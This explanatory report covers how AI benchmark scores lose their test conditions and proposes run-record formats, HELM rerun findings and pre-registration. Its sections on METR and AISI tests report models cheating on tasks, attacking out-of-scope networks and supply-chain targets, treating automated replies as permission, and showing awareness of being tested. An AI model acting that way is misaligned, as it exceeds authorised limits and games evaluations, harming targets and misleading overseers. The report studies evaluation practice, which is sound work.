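The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident on July 28, in a test where internet access was deliberate. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, reports that AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools but to attack only its simulated networks. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but an agent can't tell from such a list how to treat anything it omits.

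AISI stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI as admitting that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

AISI found 19 out-of-scope cases in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8% of runs were affected. It is easy to misquote this as 16% by dividing 19 by 122, but some runs had more than one case. Nine of the affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

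Anthropic and AISI both stopped work because of an incident, and neither had misread a score. A wrong setting that harms nobody usually leads only to a corrected number. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The launch post listed 63.4 for the professional version of the test, and the card now gives 64.7. Nothing suggests that the error affected the release.

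### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

METR, the non-profit research group that developed the measure, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different answers. METR (2026) gives an estimate for each way of treating attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow:

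| How METR scores cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

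P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves 8 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 2. If β is 1, the formula reduces to

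h = 16 hours × successes / failures

- If cheating counts as failure, there are 8 successes and 12 failures, and the horizon is about 11 hours.
- Without the cheating attempts, there are 8 successes and 2 failures, and it is 64 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, there are 18 successes and 2 failures, and it is 144 hours.

The two higher figures are far beyond the 16-hour tasks the model attempted, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks and also estimates β, but it has the same weakness. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

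None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. The confidence intervals don't help to choose between the rules, because each is calculated under a single rule. The interval in "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" excludes both of the other estimates, so someone who copied only that figure would understate the uncertainty while appearing to report it.

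METR believes that test conditions, such as the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, can also affect how much a model cheats. It had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. AISI found cheating too, reporting in July that it had occurred in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research and whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It concluded that neither was true, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

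Earlier, when METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement, its reasons included an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule changed which evidence METR used, but apparently not its conclusion. METR could set the figures aside because it knew how much they depended on the rule, whereas a risk assessor who had received only one figure would have had no reason to disregard it.

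Outsiders have only METR's account of what it relied on, so this change of evidence remains a claim. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Like scores on the Artificial Analysis index, time horizons are comparable only within one version. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before changing its task suite in January 2026, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1. In March it also corrected its calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction is small compared with the 24-fold difference between counting cheating as failure and counting it as success, but it is harder to notice because the name of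 the measure stayed the same.

### Which model stays within bounds?

In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows what people intend. One piece of evidence was a test of whether a model facing a very hard task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. On September 28, AISI published test results with the two models in the opposite order, at 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra.

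AISI's own report is Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. The two tests had these conditions:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| Tasks | The hardest problems from ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark | Invented scenarios in which earlier attempts had failed |
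| Off-limits target | Services that OpenAI had planted around the task | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| What counted | A substantial attack on a planted service | Reaching the last of five stages of an attack |
| Environment | The benchmark's own, with planted services | Language models simulated the tools |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |

The tests differ in more than strictness, so their percentages cannot be converted into one another. A model can learn to leave the infrastructure around its test alone and still misjudge what it may do on the internet. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left a cyber evaluation. It did not train Astra on similar planted services, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra's 0% is evidence that this training carried over to one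 unfamiliar situation. OpenAI cautions that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect in AISI's test. The standard version listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. Souly and colleagues then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" and tested it on the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing. Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs with the standard wording and in 4 of 49 with the added sentence.

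A default in the scaffold may also have affected the ranking. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always replied automatically with an instruction to go on and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so a reply of "no" would not have changed its rate, but it might have lowered Astra's. Such automatic replies are standard in agent tests, so evaluators could easily leave them out of a description of the run. The default doesn't excuse Astra's behaviour, because Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

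Souly and colleagues consider the simulation the main limitation. Astra said more often than the older models that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead. This may explain part of the gap between the models, but the researchers can't tell how much. They still find the results concerning, because Astra also went ahead against targets it had described as probably real.

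The two headline comparisons are not the only published figures. For Astra alone, AISI's work has produced five:

| Version of AISI's test | Standard instructions | With a clearer statement of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, in OpenAI's system card | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Final version, main result | 29.2% | – |
| Final version, ten selected scenarios | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

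AISI made the simulation more realistic between the two versions, so the rise from 12% to 29.2% does not mean that Astra got worse. The 52% is high partly because AISI chose those 10 scenarios because of how Astra behaved in them, but they can't explain much of the main result. Even if the 29.2% covers all 100 of AISI's scenarios, Astra's rate on the other 90 would still be about 27%.

Help Net Security's headline says that Astra acted "despite being told not to", and the article gives the rate as 29.2%. That rate comes from the test with standard instructions, so a reader who applied it to the headline would be mixing two versions of the test. The article correctly adds that Astra did this only occasionally once AISI had made the scope explicit.

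OpenAI has also published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own test: 48.2% in the launch table, 55.4% in the main text of the system card, and 59.6% in an appendix added on September 22. The appendix used a slightly updated version of the test. The first two figures may differ because the card's is for maximum reasoning effort, while the launch table reports each model's best result at any effort. Astra's figure is zero each time, so the order of the two models doesn't change.

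Other tests mostly favour Astra, at least on ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a test of office work, Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added the default user instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. This reduced Astra's lead from 15 percentage points to 5, so a customer who saw only the results without those instructions would overestimate the benefit of switching from Sol to Astra.

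Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found little misbehaviour in Astra. But at maximum effort, 50.6% of the model's samples showed awareness of being tested, so Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

No public document shows that OpenAI or anyone else changed a release decision because of these tests. The people who approved Astra probably knew AISI's earlier result, since the system card reports it with the number of runs. AISI published the 29.2% figure 25 days after the launch. OpenAI did revise the system card on September 9, expanding its account of how the tests relate to training and what they can't establish.

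A company's security team could still make a bad decision if it saw only one pair of numbers. The launch post's main text gives OpenAI's comparison but not AISI's, so a team that read only that text might give Astra more freedom than its predecessor. A team that read only about AISI's test might keep using Sol, which did worse in OpenAI's test. AISI's advice to rely on isolation and monitoring as well as the model's judgement is sensible for both models.

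AISI later ran a similar test on more models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds most often. Claude Opus 4.8 frequently reached the limit on how much text it could handle in a run, so its rates could have been higher without that limit.

### Public advice after a test with a set-up error

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the results in public advice issued at the same time, which recommended that organisations revisit their risk assessments. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the NCSC recommended treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

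Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router in the test gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into themselves. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder were already inside. The models had no login details, however. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no human defenders were watching the network.

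AISI disclosed all of this, and the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation, so the conditions did reach the people giving the advice. It is unknown whether they would have advised differently if the models had started outside the network. The misreading Haigh warned against matters most to an organisation whose risk assessment relies on keeping intruders out, and less to one that already plans for an intruder inside. AISI intends to test both starting positions in the next version.

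Press coverage left out some of the conditions. Engadget's article does not mention the set-up error, and the "five hours" in its headline is the time of the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, whose median was about 15 hours. Several reports also say that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. It finished 11, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the evaluator excludes that run and 92% if the evaluator counts it as a failure. The choice makes little difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

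### How people who choose models use scores

A lost condition is more likely to change a decision when the person deciding relies heavily on published scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Interviewees in research, product development and policy treated benchmarks as a sign of which model was better, but they disagreed on whether that was enough to act on.

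Academic researchers generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of progress. People in product and policy roles often found benchmarks, even internal ones made for a specific task, inadequate for important decisions. They complained that some benchmarks had unclear goals and that the tasks did not resemble real use.

If these interviews are representative, lost conditions should do more damage in research, such as when a team picks a training method, than in a company that tests a model itself before adopting it. A misread score could still affect which models the company chooses to test. The study can't show how often either happens, because it relies on only 19 people describing their own habits. It also predates most of the agent benchmarks whose scores depend heavily on the scaffold.

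More recent evidence suggests something similar, but there is little of it. The policy specialists in Reuel and colleagues' interviews, who wanted clear takeaways, may be more likely to act on a conclusion without seeing the conditions. Companies that build on AI models do seem to run their own tests. In OpenAI's launch post for Astra, the software company Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street praise the model's results on internal benchmarks, and the legal-software company Harvey refers to its own early testing. OpenAI chose these endorsements, and none gives a score or a test condition.

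## What should the record of a benchmark run contain?

A run record is a structured file that keeps a score together with the conditions of the test. In the 100-task example, it would have shown the manager that Model A solved 54 tasks, failed 36 and did not start 10. Batzner and colleagues propose Every Eval Ever, a shared format for the results of any benchmark. Each record covers one run of one model and is stored as JSON, a text format that programs can read easily.

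### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

- *Source*: who ran the evaluation, and whether that was the model's developer or an independent party. The contributor also enters whether the score comes directly from a run or from a published page, such as a leaderboard.
- *Model and access*: the model's name, and either the online platform that served it or the software that ran it locally.
- *Generation settings*: temperature, length limit, number of samples and stop sequences (pieces of text at which the software ends an answer). For an agent, the tools, limits and sandbox also go here.
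- *Results and the meaning of the metric*: each score, with its possible range and whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test that measures toxic language, but poor on one that measures how often a model's programs work.
- *Answers to each task* (optional): a second file with the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score for every task. For an agent, this file includes the tool calls.

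Another required field gives the name and version of the harness. The generation settings and the date of the run are not required.

A contributor could fill in every required field and still leave out the ten crashes from the 100-task run. The results block can record the sample count of 90, but individual crashes go in the error field of the optional file.

About 150 researchers commented on the format. A setting got its own field only if it met three conditions: at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. The first condition keeps the format practical, but it also means a setting nobody reports yet can't get a field. Contributors can still enter such a setting under "additional details", in their own words.

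### Why the format accepts blanks and keeps old runs

Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because most published results don't report a temperature, and requiring one would exclude them. Contributors who don't know a setting must leave the field out and mark it as missing rather than enter the usual default. A reader who saw a temperature of 0 would assume that the evaluator had used 0.

Contributors don't yet mark missing values consistently. Where a record names no platform, about four fifths of the entries are blank and the rest contain the word "unknown". As of July 2026, the project had not decided whether "unknown" suits every kind of field, including numbers, according to *Review summary*, a list of comments on version 0.2.2 of the format by EvalEval, the research coalition behind it. Readers also can't tell from a blank whether the evaluator relied on a default, forgot to log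 the value or had no such setting to choose. Separate codes for these cases would be more useful, since only some of them justify emailing the evaluator.

The project gives each run its own random identifier and never overwrites an accepted record. It keeps runs separate even when their recorded model, benchmark and settings match, because repeated runs with identical settings can produce different scores, and two incomplete records can look identical only because both omit the setting that differed. The database therefore keeps both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, each with the name of its harness.

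To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old record gets a pointer to the new one. If a record turns out to be based on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give the reason, but don't delete it, so that anyone who used the faulty score in an analysis can find out what went wrong. Batzner and colleagues describe this procedure as a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution.

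Keeping everything makes more work for the analyst, who has to recognise when two contributors have submitted the same run. It also requires unique identifiers. According to EvalEval, the software once gave the same file name to results from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two tests unrelated to ARC Prize. The project has closed that issue.

### Two records for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's two best-known scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, show what the format can and can't distinguish. The entries below come from two ARC Prize documents, its report on the model and its testing policy. "Not stated" means neither document gives the value.

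| Field | 62.7% run | 99.9% run |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | ARC Prize, independent of OpenAI | Same |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, no dated version | Same |
| Platform | Presumably OpenAI's, interface version not stated | Same |
| Test software | ARC Prize's public code, version not stated | Same |
| Task set | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | Same |
| What the model keeps between moves | Its visible notes | Hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted |
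| Reasoning effort | Max | High |
| Temperature | Not stated | Not stated |
| Token limit | Set in a configuration file, not stated in the report | Same |
| Tools | No code execution or web search by default | Same |
| Number of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Date of run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Tokens and time | Only comparisons across many runs | Same |

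The runs differ in both memory and reasoning effort, but a reader who knew only the names of the harnesses would attribute the whole 37-point difference to memory. Pairs of runs with equal effort better show the effect of memory. They differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

Memory is the more important of the two conditions, but Batzner and colleagues describe no field for what a model may keep between moves. A contributor would probably enter it under additional details. One might write "Provider Adapter" and another "compaction on", and a program that compares records could not match the two entries, although they mean the same set-up. The project's automatic importer for ARC Prize's leaderboard wouldn't necessarily help. Batzner and colleagues mention the score and the costs but no harness in their description of it, which they wrote before ARC Prize began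 to label its harnesses.

The readable identifiers of the two records would not show the difference either, because they contain only the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time. One reviewer in EvalEval's list asked what happens when the same model runs with different settings. Another replied that the time keeps the identifiers unique, but the project has no good readable way to mark slightly different settings.

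Even the first row, the evaluator's relationship to the model, can be ambiguous. The format offers "first party", "third party" and "self", where "self" means that the contributors ran the test. If ARC Prize submitted its own results, both "third party" and "self" would fit. Reuel and colleagues, who use the same data, list "collaborative" instead of "self". In July 2026 the project was still discussing how to define this field.

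ARC Prize's policy caps each run on the semi-private games at $10,000, and both runs cost far more. ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in its report on Astra. The cap may be out of date, but readers can notice the conflict only because ARC Prize published the costs alongside the scores.

Even with a full record, an outsider could not repeat either run. The record's benchmark field can cite *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the games, but ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games secret so that nobody can train on them. When a test is secret, readers can use the record to judge whether two scores are comparable, but they have to trust the evaluator for everything else.

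### Which MATH?

The record should name the benchmark as carefully as it states the settings, because scores on different sets of problems can both appear in a table as "MATH". Reinforcement learning researchers test their models on MATH-500, while Hugging Face's second leaderboard used 1,324 hard problems from the same family.

Evaluation Cards, the tool from Reuel and colleagues, gives each score a path with five levels in place of a single benchmark name. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH:

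| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With the path, a reader can see that the 0.994 does not directly measure performance on the 1,324 harder problems. The tool can also attach a warning about missing settings to one model's result on one path instead of to everything called MATH. Ten of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed raised or discussed the problem of treating a benchmark as a single thing.

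The levels also address a gap in Every Eval Ever. One commenter in EvalEval's review complained that an average over a suite of tests looks the same as a score on a single test, so their software can't reliably distinguish them. Another cited Global MMLU Lite, which has a score for each language and an average over all of them. In the five-level path, each language would be a split, and the average would belong one level higher.

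However, the path identifies what an evaluator measured, but not how they measured it. Both of Astra's runs would have the same path, from the ARC-AGI family through ARC-AGI-3 and the semi-private set to the same scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues intend the hierarchy to separate results with different set-ups, and a contributor could enter each harness as a split. Otherwise, only the settings, which their tool compares separately, would distinguish the runs. The path also depends on software that matches names, which was wrong for more than a fifth of the benchmarks in their own check.

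### What the harness can log by itself

The engineer in the 100-task example left out the scaffold because it was the same for all her models. A harness doesn't make that kind of judgement, so software is the better source for routine settings. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that turn the logs of three common frameworks into records:

- Inspect, AISI's framework, produces a log with the task, the dataset, the versions of its software packages, the generation settings, the tools and the sandbox. It can also include the messages and errors from each attempt. The service's reply sometimes gives a more exact model name than the evaluator typed, which allows the converter to replace "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".
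- HELM spreads the same kind of information over several files. If the file with the overall statistics is missing, the converted record may contain no overall scores.
- EleutherAI's harness logs its own version, the date, the number of samples and the settings of each task. It saves individual answers only if the evaluator switches this on.

The version number of a whole harness is imprecise, because a new release may change the code for only one test. EleutherAI's harness also gives each task definition its own version number, but Batzner and colleagues don't list this number among their converter's fields. A commit is more exact than either, because it identifies one saved state of the code, including changes that haven't been released yet. A harness can log the commit automatically, but the commit doesn't cover edits the evaluator never committed.

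Converters can also introduce errors. If EleutherAI's log contains no score for an answer, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong, which is the kind of silent default the format is meant to prevent. Suppose Model A's ten crashed tasks appeared in such a log without a score. The record would show an average of 60% next to individual results that average 54%, and readers couldn't tell that the ten zeros were crashes.

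A complete log is also of little use to outsiders if it stays on the evaluator's computer. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the software saves an online scorecard for every run but trims long outputs and reasoning to keep the data sent with each action within 16 KB. The full responses are kept only in recordings on the machine that ran the test.

### Identifying the test environment

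For an agent, the evaluator also has to identify the computer environment the agent worked in. Benchmarks usually supply this as a container image, a package with the operating system, programs and files for the task. A tag such as "latest" can later refer to a different image, so the record should give the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents. Changing a single file changes the digest, so two evaluators with the same digest used the same image.

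An evaluator should log the digest of the image that actually ran and keep a copy of the image, since nobody can reconstruct its contents from the digest. Publishing the build instructions is not enough. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, supplies a build file, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the image's digest will vary from one build to the next. One common reason is that the instructions download whatever version of a package is current.

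A digest doesn't cover conditions outside the image, such as internet access, the hosted model, or the limits on memory and processing power that affected Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores. The five fields in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit therefore cover much more than the environment, including the version of the program that marks the answers, the system prompt, the rule for stopping an attempt and the date of the run. Under the audit, "greedy decoding" (always choosing the most probable word) isn't a full description of the settings, because it leaves out the length limit and the software. The fields also include the number of failures of each kind, such as refusals, endless loops, time-outs and faults in the environment. That count would have recorded the ten crashes even without the individual answers.

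Two sets of results in the Every Eval Ever database show why a record also needs the scaffold and the cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 by 77.8% to 42.2% in Claude Code. In another scaffold, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 lost by 42.2% to 51.1%. A record without the scaffold could support either ranking. On CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both Codex and OpenClaw, but the average cost per task was about $0.70 in Codex and $1.00 in OpenClaw. These appear to be single results, so the equal scores may be partly luck.

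### Other reporting formats

Every Eval Ever is one of many proposals for documenting evaluations. Reuel and colleagues classify BenchmarkCards, Eval Factsheets, STREAM and EvalCards by which parts of an evaluation they cover. EvalCards is a different project from their own Evaluation Cards. The third column below is an inference from each format's purpose:

| Format | What it asks for | Mainly useful to | What it leaves out |
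|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | How a benchmark was built and scored, where its data come from, and its limits | Someone choosing a benchmark | All settings of a particular run |
| Eval Factsheets | Part of what to report about an evaluation | People who document evaluations | A structured log of prompts, settings and outputs |
| STREAM | Part of what to report about an evaluation | Developers who write model reports, and their reviewers | The same |
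| EvalCards | Part of what to report about an evaluation | Readers of results published with a model | The same |
| Every Eval Ever | Settings, scores and optional answers for each run | Researchers who compare or reuse results | A full description of the benchmark |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmark descriptions and run records together | Researchers and policy staff, in separate views | Pilot runs and plans made before the test |

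BenchmarkCards would not separate Astra's two runs, because a card describes ARC-AGI-3 and not a model's attempt at it. The next three formats might, if they call for a written description of the harness. Reuel and colleagues rate each format as a whole, so their comparison can't show whether a particular setting, such as temperature, is included in STREAM. The three formats lack a standard layout for the run's data, which a program would need to compare thousands of results.

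The developers of one of the formats made the comparison, and they credit only their own with full coverage in every category. They did derive its contents systematically, from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on evaluation practice. But they left out items that evaluators rarely publish, such as pilot runs, because a form that nobody can fill in from existing documents would probably go unused. Every Eval Ever made a similar compromise in its choice of fields.

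### What a rerun of HELM found

Batzner and colleagues also used their HELM rerun, which uncovered mismatched questions and empty answers, to test whether such records help to find faults. They converted their own results and HELM's official ones into Every Eval Ever records and made 42 comparisons, covering three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen tests. To make sure they compared the same questions, they matched answers by a hash, a short code computed from the prompt and the correct answer.

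The matching worked in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three all came from Entity-Matching, a test in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same numbers, but none of the hashes matched.

HELM builds this test by drawing rows at random from a table of possible pairs. It uses a fixed seed, so the draw always picks the same positions, but a newer version of pandas, the software that handled the table, had changed the order of the rows. If the rows are in the order A, B, C, D and the draw picks positions 2 and 4, the test consists of B and D. If the order is C, A, D, B, the same draw gives A and B.

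The records showed the mismatch but not its cause. Batzner and colleagues traced it to pandas by running HELM's code with an older and a newer set of packages. The older set reproduced the official questions, and the newer set reproduced the questions they had gotten. A list of package versions, like the one in Inspect's logs, would have been a strong clue.

Pythia's empty official answers came from a test of logical reasoning in plain English. Both records could contain the same settings: temperature 0, at most 20 tokens, and a stop at the first line break. HELM's more detailed files showed that the model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, so the software cut it off before the first word.

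The two runs also seem to have used different services. No service was specified for the official run, so HELM's code at the time sent the request to Together.ai. The rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. Batzner and colleagues had to work this out from HELM's files and source code because the record did not contain it. The converter can fill in a platform only if the log contains its name or enough information to infer it.

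Not every disagreement is a fault. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. HELM runs this test at temperature 1.0, so answers vary from run to run. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 4%, the expected agreement between two runs is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. Two correctly executed runs of a weak model could therefore disagree on about 8% of the items. If some items are harder than others, the expected agreement is higher for the same average score.

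The formula assumes that both runs followed the same procedure, and they apparently didn't. HELM's settings specified five answers per question, and the rerun stored five, but the official file contains only one. The official score therefore probably came from one attempt and the rerun's from the best of five. Chance could still plausibly explain most of the disagreement, but someone who read only the recorded setting would have got the official run's number of attempts wrong.

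Some smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly for Pythia. The questions matched, but the model gave different answers. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that served the model, but can't rule out differences in numerical precision, how the text was split into tokens, or the saved copy of the model. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article about the project, says that the team "pinpointed procedural defects" where results diverged. That is fair for Entity-Matching and largely fair for the empty answers, but too strong for these unexplained differences.

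This was also an easy case for the format, because HELM publishes its settings and individual answers, which few evaluators do, and none of the fourteen tests involved an agent. A careful researcher could have found the same faults in HELM's own files, so the common format mainly helped by making the comparison quicker and matching questions by content. Both main faults were found using the file of individual answers, which Every Eval Ever makes optional.

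## How can the record be kept attached to the score until a decision is made?

A complete run record would not have helped the manager in the 100-task example, who saw only the launch chart. For the record to matter, every later document that reports the score has to include its main conditions or a link to them. Evaluators and publishers can make this more likely in several ways, each of which prevents a different kind of loss.

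### Version numbers and labels

If a publisher gives every changed task set a new version number, readers are less likely to compare scores from different tests. GPT-5.5's rise from 35.4% to about 75% on FrontierMath doesn't by itself show progress, because only the second score is on v2. Deciding which changes need a new number is harder, but a workable rule is to renumber whenever a change could alter an unchanged model's score. By that rule, METR should have renumbered its time horizons in March 2026, when a correction lowered the values for recent models.

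The version number also has to be part of the name that people copy. OpenAI put "v2" in Astra's results table but not in the announcement's opening text, so anyone who quoted that text left out the version.

Software that collects results can lose the version too. Reuel and colleagues faced this problem in Evaluation Cards because the same benchmark appears under many spellings. Their software stores the version separately from the name, so it can group a benchmark's results without mixing versions. It also treats pass@1 and pass@10 as one measure but keeps the number of attempts. However, it ignores certain suffixes in model names, so a compressed copy of a model can end up under the same name as the original, although compression can damage a model. The name as first reported stays in a separate field.

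Two runs on the same version can still differ in their set-up, so they need separate labels. In February 2026, Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which shows benchmark scores on the pages where people download models. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, each score has a badge showing whether the model's author submitted it, someone else did, or it was independently verified. The badge can help a buyer judge whether the source had an interest in a high score, but it does not identify the set-up. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would probably get the same badge, since ARC Prize measured both.

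The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* asks developers to disclose the decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness and its version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. "Context handling" would cover the difference in memory between Astra's two runs. A chart can't fit all of these details, but it can include the condition that differs between its bars, such as "reasoning kept" and "reasoning discarded".

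### Running the compared models again

A label can warn readers that two scores are not comparable, but getting comparable scores requires rerunning all the models in one set-up. This also keeps test conditions from being lost when a developer would otherwise copy a rival's score into its own table.

In July 2026, NIST began offering a service that tests developers' models on hidden data, with the same metrics and scoring for every model, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that process both images and text. Scale AI, a data company, also tested about 30 leading models itself on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

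Cost is an objection to rerunning tests, especially for agents, whose scores depend most on the set-up. Their reruns can be expensive, as ARC Prize spent $26,098 on a single Astra run. The average result costs much less to reproduce. The EvalEval Coalition estimates that reproducing the roughly 229,000 results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is less than five dollars per result.

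A buyer rarely needs to rerun everything. In the 100-task example, someone could repair the containers and run only the ten tasks that Model A never started. Model A has 54 successes and Model B has 57, so A needs three of the ten to tie and four to lead. Those ten attempts would settle the argument about the crashes, whereas a full rerun of both models would take 200. They would not show whether the two developers used the same scaffold.

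A common scaffold can also favour one model. The GPT models, for example, got better results in Codex CLI. If the budget allows, the evaluator can run each model in both the common scaffold and the one its developer recommends.

### Fixing the rules before the run

The engineer in the example decided after the run to leave out the crashes. She may have been right, but readers can't tell whether she would have made the same choice if it had lowered the score. To avoid this problem, a team can pre-register its study by writing down its methods and analysis before it collects any data, and storing the plan where nobody can change it unnoticed. Most countries require this for clinical trials, and many psychology journals encourage it.

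Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt the practice to AI evaluations. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The team states the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty it will accept.
2. It chooses the tests and specifies how it will analyse the results.
3. It writes a project plan and submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
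4. It tries out the set-up on a small scale and then collects the data.
5. It carries out the planned analysis and checks any unusual results.
6. It publishes or files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

For the 100-task run, the plan might have required the harness to retry each failed start three times and then count the task as failed. If the containers kept crashing, Model A's score would be 54%. The engineer could also report 60%, but she would have to explain why she had added it.

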